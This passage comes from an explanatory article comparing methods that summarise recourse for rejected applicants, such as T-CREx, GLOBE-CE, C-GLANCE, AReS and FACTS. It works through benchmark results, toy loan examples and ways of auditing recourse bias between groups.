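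This omission is harder to repair, because the grid depends on it. If cost included distance, applicants earning £26,000 and £44,000 could have different best rules despite being in the same cell, and one point would no longer represent everyone there. Bewley and colleagues checked how much this mattered by measuring the distance from each test record to the nearest point in its target region, summing percentile shifts over all features. Both variants of T-CREx had shorter distances than AReS and LORE on seven of the nine data sets. RF-OCSE had the shortest distances on most data sets, and T-CREx with the 90% threshold had the shortest on three. The 90% variant always had shorter distances than the 99% variant, probably because its target regions are larger and so tend to be closer to any given person.

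Another limit is the size of the grid. With *m* maximal rules and *D* features, it can have up to

(2*m* + 1)^*D*

cells, because each rule can add two limits to every feature. A single rule with two limits on each of the 23 features in HELOC would produce 3²³ cells, or about 94 billion. Real grids are much smaller, since a rule from a tree usually mentions only a few features and the others don't need dividing. The researchers still had to stop runs that exceeded 100,000 cells, which happened more often with many trees and high accuracy thresholds.

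In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) solve the distance problem for models that combine decision trees. Their program divides the feature space into boxes where the model's output is constant, and indexes the boxes so that it can quickly find the nearest one with the desired output. The resulting change is provably the smallest possible. Users can weight features differently when measuring the change, or prohibit changes to some of them.

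Building the boxes took almost two hours for a forest of 1,000 trees on a medical data set, but each lookup then took about 34 milliseconds. Stopping after a million boxes cut the building time to three minutes, and every answer in the tests was still provably optimal. However, a million boxes are too many for a loan manager to read as a summary. The program also needs access to the model's internal structure, whereas T-CREx needs only the model's outputs.

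### Why a 90% region does not mean a 90% success rate

A region's accuracy is measured on the people already in it. People who follow a T-CREx rule to get there may differ from them in ways the rule doesn't cover.

In the example, the model approves 18 of the 20 applicants with an income above £45,000. Suppose the other two have defaulted on a loan, and the model rejects everyone who has. Suppose also that 20 rejected applicants receive the advice to raise their income above £45,000, and 12 of them have defaulted. If all 20 follow the advice and nothing else about them changes, the model will approve only eight. The advice then has a success rate of 40%, even though the region is 90% accurate.

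A simpler failure comes from the cost function. The two rejected applicants who earn more than £45,000 are already in the "high income" region, so this is their lowest-cost rule, and T-CREx gives them nothing to change.

Where people enter a region can also matter. Existing members are spread throughout it, while someone who makes the smallest sufficient change ends up just inside the edge, where the model may reject more people. The accuracy figure can also be based on very few records. In the diabetes data, a region containing 2% of the training records has about 14 people, so two rejections would bring its accuracy below 90%.

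These differences help explain why Chatzis and colleagues found a 77% failure rate for rules with a 90% threshold, and why the later *CEL* benchmark reports very low success rates for T-CREx.

Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies*, had already defined a probability that takes the person's other features into account. (Amoukou later co-wrote the T-CREx paper.) If *C* is the set of target ranges for the features that change, the two quantities are

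T-CREx: P(wanted output | record lies in *R*)

Amoukou and Brunel: P(wanted output | changed features lie in *C*, all other features equal this person's own).

In the example, the second probability is zero for an applicant who has defaulted, so the method would have to look for a different rule. It estimates these probabilities with a random forest and looks for the smallest set of features that gives a high chance of changing the output.

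But a rule that depends on all of one person's unchanged features is specific to that person. To cover a group, Amoukou and Brunel only require the unchanged features to lie within certain ranges, which brings back part of the problem. In their illustration, a 25-year-old who earns 45,000 and works 25 hours a week would get a loan with high probability by earning at least 48,000 and working at least 40 hours. The shared rule for people aged 20 to 30 with similar incomes requires only 40,000 and 35 hours. This person could satisfy the shared rule by working ten more hours a week for the same income, but would still meet neither condition of the individual rule.

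## What if people share a direction of change, or choose from a short list?

A rule that names a destination lets the size of the change differ from person to person. GLOBE-CE, by Ley and colleagues, also allows this. Everyone in a group changes the same features in the same proportions, but each person goes only as far as they need to. C-GLANCE, which Kavouras and colleagues published with the tree-based T-GLANCE, keeps the size of each action fixed but does not use subgroups. It produces a short list of actions, and each person uses the one that works for them and takes the least effort.

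### One direction, many amounts

A direction δ is a set of changes in fixed proportions, such as £1,000 more income for every £500 less debt. A person with features *x* moves to

*x*′ = *x* + *k*δ,

where *k* is the smallest amount that brings the favourable output for this person. In the example of ten applicants who fall short of an income threshold by £1,000 to £8,000, the direction is simply "earn more", and *k* is each applicant's own shortfall. The auditor can then set a maximum amount and see how many people it would help.

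| Largest raise allowed | Effectiveness | Mean cost over successes |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 20% | 1.0 |
| £2,000 | 40% | 1.5 |
| £3,000 | 60% | 2.0 |
| £4,000 | 80% | 2.5 |
| £8,000 | 100% | 3.6 |

These rows are points on the coverage-cost curve that GLOBE-CE draws for each direction. The fixed action "+4 for everyone" also helps 80% of the applicants, but at a mean cost of 4 instead of 2.5. More generally, if a fixed action works for a whole group, then letting each person move in the same direction only as far as they need to also works for the whole group. This costs no more, as long as smaller changes have lower costs, because nobody has to go further than the fixed action and most people can stop earlier.

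To find a direction for a group, GLOBE-CE draws many random ones, all with the same cost and each changing only a few features, and applies each one to everyone in the group. It keeps the direction that changes the most predictions. It then scales that direction by many different amounts and records the lowest-cost change that works for each person. The procedure needs only the model's outputs.

The cost at which the program draws and compares directions can affect which one it keeps. Suppose direction A helps 60 people at a cost of 2 and 65 at a cost of 5, while direction B helps 50 at a cost of 2 and 95 at a cost of 5. If the program compares them at a cost of 2, it keeps A, although B would help 30 more people if the auditor were willing to accept a cost of 5.

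A single direction also works poorly when people need different kinds of change. A variant called dGLOBE-CE therefore keeps several directions, choosing each new one for what it adds to the earlier ones. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) has the program find both the groups and a direction for each, with a penalty to keep the number of groups down. Its formula gives a global explanation when everyone shares one direction and individual explanations when there are as many directions as people.

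### A direction is also a set of rules

Adding a vector can also change a category such as housing. Models usually store a category as a one-hot vector, which has one slot for each value, with a 1 in the person's slot and 0 in the others. If the slots are (own, rent, free), a tenant is (0, 1, 0). After fractions are added to these numbers, the vector no longer represents a category, so GLOBE-CE assigns the person to the slot with the highest number.

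Take the direction δ = (0.5, 0.1, −0.3) and scale it up:

| Amount *k* | Someone who rents | Someone in free housing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1.1, −0.3): still rents | (0.5, 0.1, 0.7): still in free housing |
| 2 | (1.0, 1.2, −0.6): still rents | (1.0, 0.2, 0.4): owns |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.3, −0.9): owns | (1.5, 0.3, 0.1): owns |

Owners always stay owners, since their highest slot only gets higher. At *k* = 2 the vector therefore has the same effect as the rule "if free housing, then own". At *k* = 3 it has the same effect as two rules, "if free housing, then own" and "if rent, then own".

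Ley and colleagues prove that this always happens. Let *m* be the slot where δ is largest. A person in category *i* has 1 + *k*δᵢ in their own slot after the change, and the highest of the other slots is *m*, with *k*δₘ. They can only stay where they are or move to *m*, and they move when

*k* > 1 / (δₘ − δᵢ).

Every rule for this feature therefore has the same "then" value. In the example, the thresholds are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for free housing and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for renting. As *k* grows, the categories with the lowest entries in δ move first, and once a rule appears, it stays.

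Conversely, a vector can reproduce any set of rules with one "then" value. The vector has 2 in the target slot, 0 in the slots of people who should move and 1.5 in the slots of people who should stay, with *k* = 1. But no single vector can both turn tenants into owners and turn people in free housing into tenants, whereas AReS could put both rules into one summary.

Because the rules arrive one at a time, GLOBE-CE can list them in what Ley and colleagues call a cumulative rules chart. Suppose a model approves only homeowners with a guarantor, and has rejected 100 people. The direction above now also adds 0.3 to the slot "guarantor" and −0.2 to "no guarantor", so people without one get one when *k* passes 2. If each change of category costs 1, the chart looks like this:

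| Amount | Rule added | Newly approved | Effectiveness so far | Mean cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.25 | If free housing, then own | 10 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Above 2 | If no guarantor, then guarantor | 35 | 45% | 1.33 |
| Above 2.5 | If rent, then own | 55 | 100% | 1.40 |

The first rule helps the ten people in free housing who already have a guarantor. The second helps 20 owners, who need only a guarantor, and 15 people in free housing, who need both changes. The third helps 30 tenants who have a guarantor and 25 who don't.

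Thirty of the tenants in the last row need just one change, like the ten people in the first row. These tenants come last because of the numbers in δ, so an auditor can't conclude from a rule's late position that the people it helps are further from approval.

Unlike categorical features, numerical features move a little further with every increase in *k*, so a direction that includes income gives a continuous range of raises. A direction with only categorical features gives just a few rules, however finely the program divides the amounts.

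### C-GLANCE: a short list of fixed actions

C-GLANCE searches for a few actions that together work for nearly everyone. Each action works for a certain set of people, so even if we ignore cost, finding the best list means picking the *s* sets that together contain the most people. This is a classic problem called maximum coverage, and Kavouras and colleagues use it to prove that finding the best list is NP-hard. An efficient exact method for large cases is therefore unlikely to exist, and C-GLANCE uses a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best list.

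It first divides the affected people into many small clusters with similar records. Like T-GLANCE, it then generates several candidate actions for the average record in each cluster. By default, Kavouras and colleagues' software starts with 100 clusters and generates five actions for each, which gives 500 candidates.

The program then repeatedly merges two clusters and pools their actions, until only *s* clusters are left. The pair to merge is the one with the smallest value of

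distance between average records + distance between average actions.

For example, suppose there are three clusters, and distance is the difference in income plus the difference in debt, in thousands of pounds.

| Cluster | Average income | Average debt | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 10 | Income +3 |
| B | 26 | 12 | Debt −6 |
| C | 31 | 14 | Income +3, debt −1 |

A and B have the most similar records, at a distance of 4, but their actions are 9 apart, for a sum of 13. A and C have records 7 apart and actions only 1 apart, for a sum of 8, so C-GLANCE merges those two. If it compared only the records, it would merge A with B and then need one action for both people who need a raise and people who need to pay off debt.

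In the last step, the program keeps only the most effective pooled action for each remaining cluster, then discards the clusters. Someone whose own cluster's action fails can still use one from another cluster.

Other researchers use exact optimisation to find shared recourse. In *Mathematical Optimization Modelling for Group Counterfactual Explanations*, Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024) treat the problem like deciding where to build warehouses, with people as the customers, counterfactual records as the sites and the cost of change as the cost of transport. One of their four versions chooses a few shared records and assigns people to them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a related method by Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe that searches for a small set of shared actions, an approach closer to C-GLANCE.

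### How well the two methods work

Ley and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that GLOBE-CE was much faster and more reliable than AReS. Kavouras and colleagues provide the most useful figures for comparing it with both Fast AReS and C-GLANCE. They ran Ley and colleagues' published code on COMPAS, German credit, credit card default and HELOC, and added the census data. They trained three models on each data set and averaged the results over five splits. C-GLANCE could use four actions, and GLOBE-CE could use one direction with four different amounts. Each cell gives effectiveness and the mean cost, in bins moved, for the people helped.

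| Data and model | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE | C-GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 55%, 1.2 | 100%, 4.5 | 100%, 2.3 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 63%, 1.2 | 96%, 5.1 | 100%, 2.3 |
| COMPAS, XGBoost | 60%, 1.1 | 87%, 9.8 | >99%, 3.0 |
| German credit, neural network | 52%, 1.0 | 93%, 2.0 | 95%, 1.3 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 75%, 1.0 | 57%, 0.8 | 100%, 1.2 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 51%, 1.0 | 77%, 1.1 | 100%, 1.1 |
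| Card default, neural network | 19%, 1.0 | 77%, 5.1 | 100%, 1.2 |
| Card default, logistic regression | 11%, 1.1 | >99%, 3.4 | 100%, 1.1 |
| Card default, XGBoost | 32%, 1.1 | 83%, 20.8 | 98%, 3.7 |
| HELOC, neural network | 12%, 1.0 | 43%, 11.8 | >99%, 11.2 |
| HELOC, logistic regression | 9%, 1.1 | >99%, 0.6 | 100%, 1.6 |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 8%, 1.2 | 28%, 12.5 | 99%, 20.0 |
| Census, neural network | 12%, 1.0 | >99%, 4.2 | 100%, 4.6 |
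| Census, logistic regression | 12%, 1.0 | >99%, 2.7 | 100%, 1.0 |
| Census, XGBoost | 6%, 1.0 | 83%, 30.1 | >99%, 6.0 |

GLOBE-CE helped more people than Fast AReS in 14 of the 15 cases, often several times as many. It was also the fastest method, taking less than 20 seconds in every case. C-GLANCE typically took up to five minutes and Fast AReS between two and a half and seven, with some runs much longer.

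But in 11 cases, C-GLANCE beat GLOBE-CE on effectiveness or cost and did at least as well on the other. The reverse never happened. GLOBE-CE's results also varied widely. For the neural network on HELOC, its effectiveness had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the five splits, so it must have helped nearly everyone in some splits and hardly anyone in others. This may be partly because it chooses one direction from a random sample.

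The variant with several directions was usually more effective than the single direction, but its costs could be extreme. For XGBoost on HELOC, its mean cost was exactly 128 bins in all five splits. Such a constant figure looks more like the largest amount on a preset scale than a carefully chosen one, and better settings might have lowered it.

C-GLANCE's costs depend heavily on where its candidate actions come from. The table uses DiCE, a standard method that here changed features at random until the model's output changed. Kavouras and colleagues also tried their own random search, which alters only the three features that matter most to the model. For the neural network on HELOC, this reduced the mean cost from 11.2 to 2.5, but effectiveness also fell, to 94%. With actions that gave people the feature values of their nearest approved neighbours, the cost was 20.2. That is about eight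 times the cost with random search, a larger difference than most of those between methods in the table.

*CEL* also found that GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, restricted to a single group, succeeded for all or nearly all affected people, while AReS had only moderate success. It attributes the high success of GLOBE-CE and GLANCE to letting the amount of change vary. That makes sense for GLOBE-CE, but C-GLANCE, as Kavouras and colleagues describe it, uses actions with fixed amounts. It probably succeeds so often because its last step picks actions for effectiveness and ignores their cost.

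### Does a shared direction hide too many actions?

The limit of four amounts in these tests reflects a disagreement about what GLOBE-CE produces. Kavouras and colleagues argue that it solves a different problem from theirs, because a direction becomes advice only once it has an amount, and each amount is a separate action. They illustrate this with a diagram of two people, and the example below adds invented numbers to it.

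Person 1 needs £4,000 more income, and Person 2 needs £1,000 less debt. Each person's cost is their income increase plus their debt reduction, in thousands of pounds. If both follow a direction with *b* pounds of debt reduction for every pound of extra income, Person 1's cost is 4(1 + *b*) and Person 2's is 1 + 1/*b*. Their combined cost, 5 + 4*b* + 1/*b*, is lowest when *b* is ½.

| Summary | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total cost |
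|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate actions | Income +4 | Debt −1 | 5 |
| Best shared direction, own amounts | Income +4, debt −2 | Income +2, debt −1 | 9 |
| Best single action | Income +4, debt −1 | Income +4, debt −1 | 10 |
| Single action on the shared direction | Income +4, debt −2 | Income +4, debt −2 | 12 |

The two people sharing a direction still take two different actions, at a total cost of 9, when two better-chosen actions would cost 5 in total. Picking one point on the direction to shorten the summary doesn't help, because the best single action is not on it. With more people, the shared direction could hide a different action for each person.

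In practice it grew a lot. Kavouras and colleagues also ran GLOBE-CE without the limit and counted how many actions it used. These are the results for the neural networks:

| Data | Four amounts | No limit | Actions used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100%, 4.5 | 100%, 1.1 | 186 |
| German credit | 93%, 2.0 | 96%, 1.1 | 4 |
| Card default | 77%, 5.1 | 99%, 1.1 | 18 |
| HELOC | 43%, 11.8 | 84%, 2.6 | 225 |
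| Census | >99%, 4.2 | 100%, 1.2 | 322 |

With logistic regression on the census data, the list averaged 545 actions. That is too long to read, so the objection holds when GLOBE-CE's output is treated as a list of actions.

Ley and colleagues see the range of amounts as an advantage. A reader can understand "earn between £1,000 and £8,000 more" without a list of 545 raises. The direction shows which features matter and in what proportion, and the curve shows how many people each amount would help. A fixed action gives only one point on that curve. If a direction counts as one item, the second row of the two-person table has one item and a total cost of 9, compared with 10 for the best single action. Two directions, "earn more" and "owe less", would reduce the total to 5.

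The results also change if a range of amounts counts as one item. Without the limit of four amounts, GLOBE-CE had a lower mean cost than C-GLANCE for all five neural networks, and on COMPAS, German credit and the census data it was also at least as effective. Much of C-GLANCE's advantage in the main comparison therefore comes from that limit. The limit is fair for an organisation that can run four programmes, each with a set size, but an auditor who wants to know what a model responds to learns more from the range, which is no harder to read. Even without the limit, the direction can't help everyone. With XGBoost on HELOC, GLOBE-CE was only 30% effective, compared with 99% for C-GLANCE's four actions.

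Unlike a fixed action, a range doesn't tell a particular person how much to change. To include this in the summary, Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations*, learn a single formula that turns any group member's record into a counterfactual one. In the simplest case, it multiplies each feature by one number and adds another. If the formula for income were "half your income plus £25,000", someone on £30,000 would need £40,000 and someone on £44,000 would need £47,000. New applicants can work out their own target without another search. In the experiments with linear models, the formula required only negligibly larger changes than optimising each person's change separately.

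### Who decides which action a person takes

Kavouras and colleagues call a summary implicit if each person takes the lowest-cost action that works for them, and explicit if a person's features determine the action. C-GLANCE's lists are implicit, while AReS and the tree methods produce explicit summaries.

For the six applicants in the tree example, an implicit summary would list two actions, "ask for a smaller loan" and "find a guarantor". If each applicant takes the lowest-cost action that works, the total cost is 14, the same as for the tree that splits on jobs and less than the 18 for the tree that splits on home ownership. An explicit summary with the same actions can match an implicit summary's score but not beat it, because letting each person choose never does worse than assigning actions by subgroup.

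That score assumes that people know which action will work. In the experiments, the program finds out by trying every action on the model for every person. A rejected applicant with only the list can't do this. If all six applicants chose the smaller loan because it was the easier change, four of them would be rejected again. Directions have the same weakness, since "earn more" doesn't help much if the applicant doesn't know how much more. A bank could run the model for each applicant and tell them which action would work, but then it could just as easily give them individual advice.

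Implicit summaries are therefore better suited to organisations than to applicants. Kavouras and colleagues recommend them for understanding a model as a whole and for measures open to the entire affected population. An auditor can learn from C-GLANCE that four measures would be enough for nearly everyone, but not who needs which measure. Explicit summaries provide that information and also let an organisation aim a measure at one subgroup.

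The list by itself supplies the "then" parts of a rule-based summary but not the "if" parts. Finding out whom each action works for requires the model. GLOBE-CE is closer to a rule-based summary. An auditor can name the groups, such as men and women, and get a direction of change for each. Each direction is equivalent to a set of ordinary rules for categorical features, but for numerical features the amount of change again depends on a test against the model.

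An auditor with a list of actions can try to recover the missing conditions by recording which action each person would take and fitting a small decision tree to those choices, much as T-CREx does with its rules. For the six applicants, the tree would need only the question about jobs. In real data, people with nearly identical records may need different actions, and the tree would then assign some of them an action that fails.

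## Which methods do best on the same data?

Most results come from researchers who tested their own method against older ones. *CEL*, published in July 2026 by Oleksii Furman, Łukasz Lenkiewicz and colleagues at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, is a more neutral test. Their benchmark includes AReS, GLOBE-CE, GLANCE and T-CREx, none of which they invented, but omits CET and SOGAR. It also includes ten methods that explain one person at a time, one of which is their own.

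### What the benchmark measures

The benchmark has 18 data sets and 14 methods. Thirteen of the data sets involve sorting records into classes, and these include the census, German credit, card default and HELOC data. The other five involve predicting a number and play no part in the results for summaries. Furman and colleagues divided each data set into five parts, set aside one part at a time, and trained a logistic regression and a neural network on the rest. Each method then had to change the model's output for people in the part set aside. The published results average over the two models and report four main measures:

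- Success: the share of changed records that get the desired output.
- Distance: how far the new record is from the old one, with numerical features scaled from 0 to 1 and each switch of category counted as a change.
- Changed features: the share of features that differ between the two records.
- Plausibility: how common records like the new one are among people who already get the desired output. A separate model, trained on the data, estimates this.

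### Results for the four summary methods

GLOBE-CE and the single-group version of GLANCE reversed the model's decision for nearly everyone. But GLANCE required larger changes than AReS did, which is usual when the whole population shares one change.

The code for GLOBE-CE, Ley and colleagues' program, makes a high success rate likely. The version in the CEL library keeps doubling the amount of change until 99.9% of the affected people get the desired output or the amount passes 100 times its starting value. A search that starts at 1 therefore stops at 128 at most. Kavouras and colleagues recorded a mean cost of exactly 128 bins on HELOC for the variant with several directions, almost certainly because the search reached this limit without helping enough people. The function that applies the change doesn't keep numerical features within a realistic range, so a large enough amount could require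 someone to work 200 hours a week.

AReS succeeded less often, and for just 17% of people on the census data. When it did succeed, the records it produced were closer to the originals than those from the other two methods, but also the least plausible. They were closer partly because AReS mainly helped people who were already near approval.

In the comparison with several groups, GLANCE again succeeded far more often than T-CREx. When T-CREx offered changes, they were smaller and more plausible, but they rarely changed the model's output. Their plausibility is expected because T-CREx sends people only to regions that already contain a minimum share of the data. Bewley and colleagues had reported better overall performance for T-CREx than for earlier rule-based methods, which is compatible with this result because none of their measures counted successes. Success matters most for recourse,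 since a small and realistic change is of little use to an applicant if the bank rejects them again.

### Why a shared change can produce unusual records

Suppose a typical member of a group of rejected applicants is 45 years old and earns £30,000, and the shared action is to earn £15,000 more. Plenty of 45-year-olds earn £45,000. But the group also includes a 19-year-old who earns £28,000, and very few 19-year-olds earn £43,000. A method that explains each person separately could tell the 19-year-old to find a guarantor instead.

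Adding the same amounts to everyone's features moves the group without changing its shape, so people at its edge stay just as far from its centre. They land among approved applicants if those applicants are spread just as widely around the new centre, but they land where there are few or no records if approved applicants are more alike than rejected ones.

Furman and colleagues found this effect when they compared GLANCE with the individual methods. GLANCE succeeded about as often, but its new records were more isolated from real ones. A shared change can also move an unusual person into a more crowded region, for example when a 50-year-old with almost no income gets an ordinary salary, so they overstate the effect when they call it inevitable.

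### Why AReS scored 99% in one paper and 17% in another

*Interpretable and Interactive Summaries of Actionable Recourses* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020), an earlier version of the AReS paper, reported an effectiveness of at least 99.5% with logistic regression on all three of its data sets. The 17% in CEL is an average over logistic regression and a neural network, so AReS can have helped at most 34% of people with logistic regression, even if it helped nobody with the neural network.

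The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Rawal and Lakkaraju never used the census data. But Kavouras and colleagues ran Fast AReS on the census data and on two of the data sets that Rawal and Lakkaraju used, and their figures are also much lower.

| Data and model | AReS, original experiments | Fast AReS, at most four rules |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 99% | 55% |
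| COMPAS, logistic regression | >99% | 63% |
| COMPAS, boosted trees | 76% | 60% |
| German credit, neural network | 78–83% | 52% |
| German credit, logistic regression | >99% | 75% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 58% | 51% |
| Census, neural network | Not tested | 12% |
| Census, logistic regression | Not tested | 12% |

The census figures are close to CEL's 17%, so that score was probably not peculiar to one experiment. But the two experiments used similar code. Kavouras and colleagues used Ley and colleagues' program, and the code on the CEL library's *AReS* documentation page has the same options that Ley and colleagues added in 2022.

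AReS can recommend different changes to different subgroups. By default, the library's code allows 20 rules and ten subgroup descriptors, as Rawal and Lakkaraju did. Furman and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they attribute its low score to a search for one fixed change that suits the entire population. The same mistake appears on the library's page *Global Methods*, which lists AReS among methods that find "universal transformations". GLANCE's result in the same benchmark also counts against the explanation, since it succeeded for nearly everyone even with a single group.

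A more likely cause is the list of candidate rules that AReS chooses from. A summary can't help anyone whom no candidate rule helps, so the list limits the summary's maximum effectiveness. In Ley and colleagues' tests on the German credit data, raising the support threshold from 22% to 32.3% lowered this maximum from 84% to 27%. Rawal and Lakkaraju used a threshold of 1%. The CEL code has no default threshold, and the main paper doesn't give the one used in the benchmark.

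A high threshold excludes more good "then" states when few people get the favourable output. Suppose the model approves 90% of the people already in a "then" state. In the census data, about 24% of people have a high income. If the model predicts a high income for the same share, such a state can include at most 24/0.9, or about 27%, of all records, so a threshold of 30% would exclude every state of this kind. Ley and colleagues' network for the German data approved 80% of applicants, so the same calculation gives a maximum of 89%, and many good states could pass the threshold.

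The library's code divides each numerical feature into ten bins of equal width. Suppose 95% of people have savings in the lowest bin because a few very rich people stretch the scale. The other nine bins share the remaining 5%, so at any frequency threshold above 5%, AReS has no rule that raises anyone's savings. Adding bins leaves even fewer people in each one. Ley and colleagues write that too few bins lead to unrealistic advice, while too many make the search for common conditions extremely slow.

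Kavouras and colleagues' results suggest that AReS missed changes that would have worked. With logistic regression on the census data, C-GLANCE's four actions had the same mean cost as Fast AReS (one bin) but helped everyone. Easy changes were evidently available, and C-GLANCE could use them because its actions don't have to lead to a common state, as those in AReS do. This requirement would explain the difference, but nobody has tested whether it does.

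The limit of four rules probably explains part of the gap on COMPAS and German credit, since AReS needs about 10 to 15 rules to reach its best results. That limit can't explain the CEL result if the benchmark used the default of 20 rules.

Running time also limits benchmarks. Kanamori and colleagues reported running times of more than three hours for AReS. A benchmark with 13 data sets, five splits and two models needs 130 runs. The original search took 45 minutes on the German data and 18 hours on HELOC. Even at 45 minutes each, the 130 runs would take about four days, and at 18 hours each, the ten HELOC runs alone would take more than a week. This is a strong reason to shorten the list of candidates.

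Rawal and Lakkaraju scored AReS's rules on the same records they had used to build them. This makes the results look better on small samples such as the German data, which has fewer than eight rejected applicants per rule. CEL sets aside part of the census data for scoring, and that part contains about 4,900 people without a high income, or almost 250 per rule. Small samples can't fully explain AReS's high scores, though, because it also had an effectiveness of at least 96% on bail records of more than 9,000 defendants. Neither CEL nor the comparisons by Kavouras and colleagues and by Chatzis and colleagues include those records.

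It is also unclear whether the 17% is a share of all affected people or only of those who received a rule, since the *CEL* library has separate measures for coverage and success. If it includes only people who received a rule, AReS helped an even smaller share of all affected people.

The cost results are even harder to reconcile because Rawal and Lakkaraju added up randomly generated feature costs, whereas CEL measures the distance between records. The library's code also omits the feature-cost part of the AReS objective, which a comment marks as "not implemented". CEL's results therefore can't confirm or refute Rawal and Lakkaraju's finding that AReS had the lowest costs.

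The evidence suggests that the low scores come more from a poor list of candidate rules than from the two-level format itself. A run on the census data with a 1% threshold would test this, but it would take very long to finish. Until then, auditors who plan to use the available code with a few minutes of computing time have reason to expect low scores.

### Choosing between the methods

No published comparison covers all the main methods. In tests so far, GLANCE has been the most dependable choice for an auditor who wants advice that works for nearly everyone, even if it requires larger changes. SOGAR is better when effort matters too, judging by Chatzis and colleagues' tests. GLOBE-CE takes only seconds, so it is useful for a first look at a model. The running times below come from different computers and data sets, so they are only a rough guide.

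| Method | Output | Does everyone get exactly one action? | Optimal? | Typical running time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | Two-level if-then rules | No, some people get several and others none | No, and its guarantee is too weak to be useful | Minutes for the fast version, up to many hours for the original | Often helps few people |
| CET | Tree with one action per leaf | Yes | No | Minutes to hours; unfinished on census data | Random search can stop far from the best tree |
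| T-GLANCE | Tree that splits on features the auditor chooses | Yes | No | Usually under 5 minutes | Ignores cost when choosing actions |
| C-GLANCE | Short list of actions | No, people choose from the list | No | Usually up to 5 minutes | Doesn't show whom each action is for |
| GLOBE-CE | A direction of change for each group | One direction, but different amounts | No | Under 20 seconds | People need the model to find their own amount |
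| T-CREx | Target regions, with rules for who should aim for which | One region, but different changes | No | Seconds | Advice often fails, and may require becoming younger |
| SOGAR | Set of trees with one action per leaf | Yes, within each tree | Yes, among the trees and actions allowed | 26 seconds to 21 minutes with a graphics card | Cost counts only the largest change in an action |

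## Can a summary show that a model makes recourse harder for one group?

A recourse summary can show that the same change works for fewer women than men, or that women need a larger change. This is recourse bias, a difference between groups in how hard it is to obtain the favourable output. Showing that the model causes the difference is much harder, because the data, the method that picked the rules and chance can also produce it.

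### Unequal predictions and unequal recourse

Most fairness tests compare predictions, such as the share of each group that a model rejects. Recourse bias concerns only the people the model has rejected, so a model can pass these tests and still have recourse bias. Two groups may have the same rejection rate even though most of the rejected people in one are just short of approval and most in the other are far from it.

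Comparing recourse alone can be just as misleading. Suppose a model approves men who earn at least £30,000 and women who earn at least £32,000. Five men and five women apply, and in both groups the incomes are £20,000, £31,000, £31,000, £31,000 and £40,000. The model rejects one man, who needs £10,000 more. It rejects four women, who need £12,000, £1,000, £1,000 and £1,000 more, or £3,750 on average. The model is stricter with women, yet the rejected women are on average closer to approval than the rejected man. An auditor therefore needs to compare rejection rates as well as recourse.

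### Why the average cost can point the wrong way

The promotion example from Kavouras and colleagues shows that the choice of measure also matters. A company's model has rejected ten employees, five of each race. The paper gives the mean costs, the shares who succeed within a budget of 2, and one outlier with a cost of 6. The other individual costs in this table are invented to match those figures.

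| | Individual costs | Mean | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race 0 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Race 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 6 | 2.2 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The mean costs suggest bias against race 1, but only because of the employee whose cost is 6. If the company considers any cost above 2 unrealistic, perhaps because nobody could manage it before the next promotion round, race 0 is worse off, since 60% of its employees can succeed compared with 80% for race 1. If the limit is 3 instead, race 1 is worse off again in this invented example.

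The last four columns are points on what Kavouras and colleagues call the effectiveness-cost distribution, which gives the share of a group that can obtain the favourable output within each cost limit. An auditor can use the whole distribution to tell whether a difference in means comes from most of the group or from one person.

### How FACTS looks for biased subgroups

Kavouras and colleagues based their auditing method, FACTS (Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups), on this distribution. FACTS searches for the subgroups in which two protected groups, such as men and women, have the most unequal options, whereas AReS searches for a short summary of everyone's options.

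FACTS first lists common conditions, as AReS does, but separately for affected men and affected women. Only conditions common enough to appear in both lists define subgroups. It then finds possible actions by listing common conditions among people who already have the favourable output, since changes that lead to those conditions are more likely to work.

Next, FACTS matches actions to subgroups. An action may change only features that the subgroup's condition mentions, and it must change at least one. For example, the subgroup "full-time, clerical job" can have the action "overtime, managerial job". Everyone in the subgroup starts with the same values for these features, so the action has the same cost for all of them. A badly chosen cost therefore affects the men and women in a subgroup equally. FACTS then applies each action to both sexes and records how often it works.

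There are two ways to combine these results over a set of actions *A* and a group *G*:

micro-effectiveness = share of *G* for whom at least one action in *A* works

macro-effectiveness = largest share of *G* for whom the same action in *A* works.

The micro view suits people who each choose their own action, while the macro view suits an organisation that applies the same action to everybody. In the promotion example, the training course would help only one racial group, and this bias appears only in the macro view.

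Finally, FACTS scores every subgroup under several definitions of fairness and ranks the subgroups by the size of the difference. The last column shows each definition applied to the ten employees, using the micro view.

| Definition | What must be equal | Needs costs? | Result for the ten employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | Share who can succeed at all | No | Fair, 100% each |
| Equal choice for recourse | Number of actions that work for at least a share φ of the group | No | Depends on the list of actions |
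| Equal effectiveness within budget | Share who can succeed at a cost of at most *c* | Yes | Against race 0 if *c* is 2, against race 1 if *c* is 3 |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | Lowest cost at which a share φ can succeed | Yes | Against race 0 if φ is 80%, against race 1 if φ is 100% |
| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | The whole distribution | Yes | Unfair, with a largest gap of 20 points |
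| Equal conditional mean recourse | Mean cost over those who can succeed | Yes | Against race 1 |

The first two definitions are for auditors who can't compare how hard different actions are, such as becoming more efficient and winning bigger contracts. If two actions would work for one employee and only one of them would work for another, the second employee has less choice, however hard the actions are.

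### An audited subgroup

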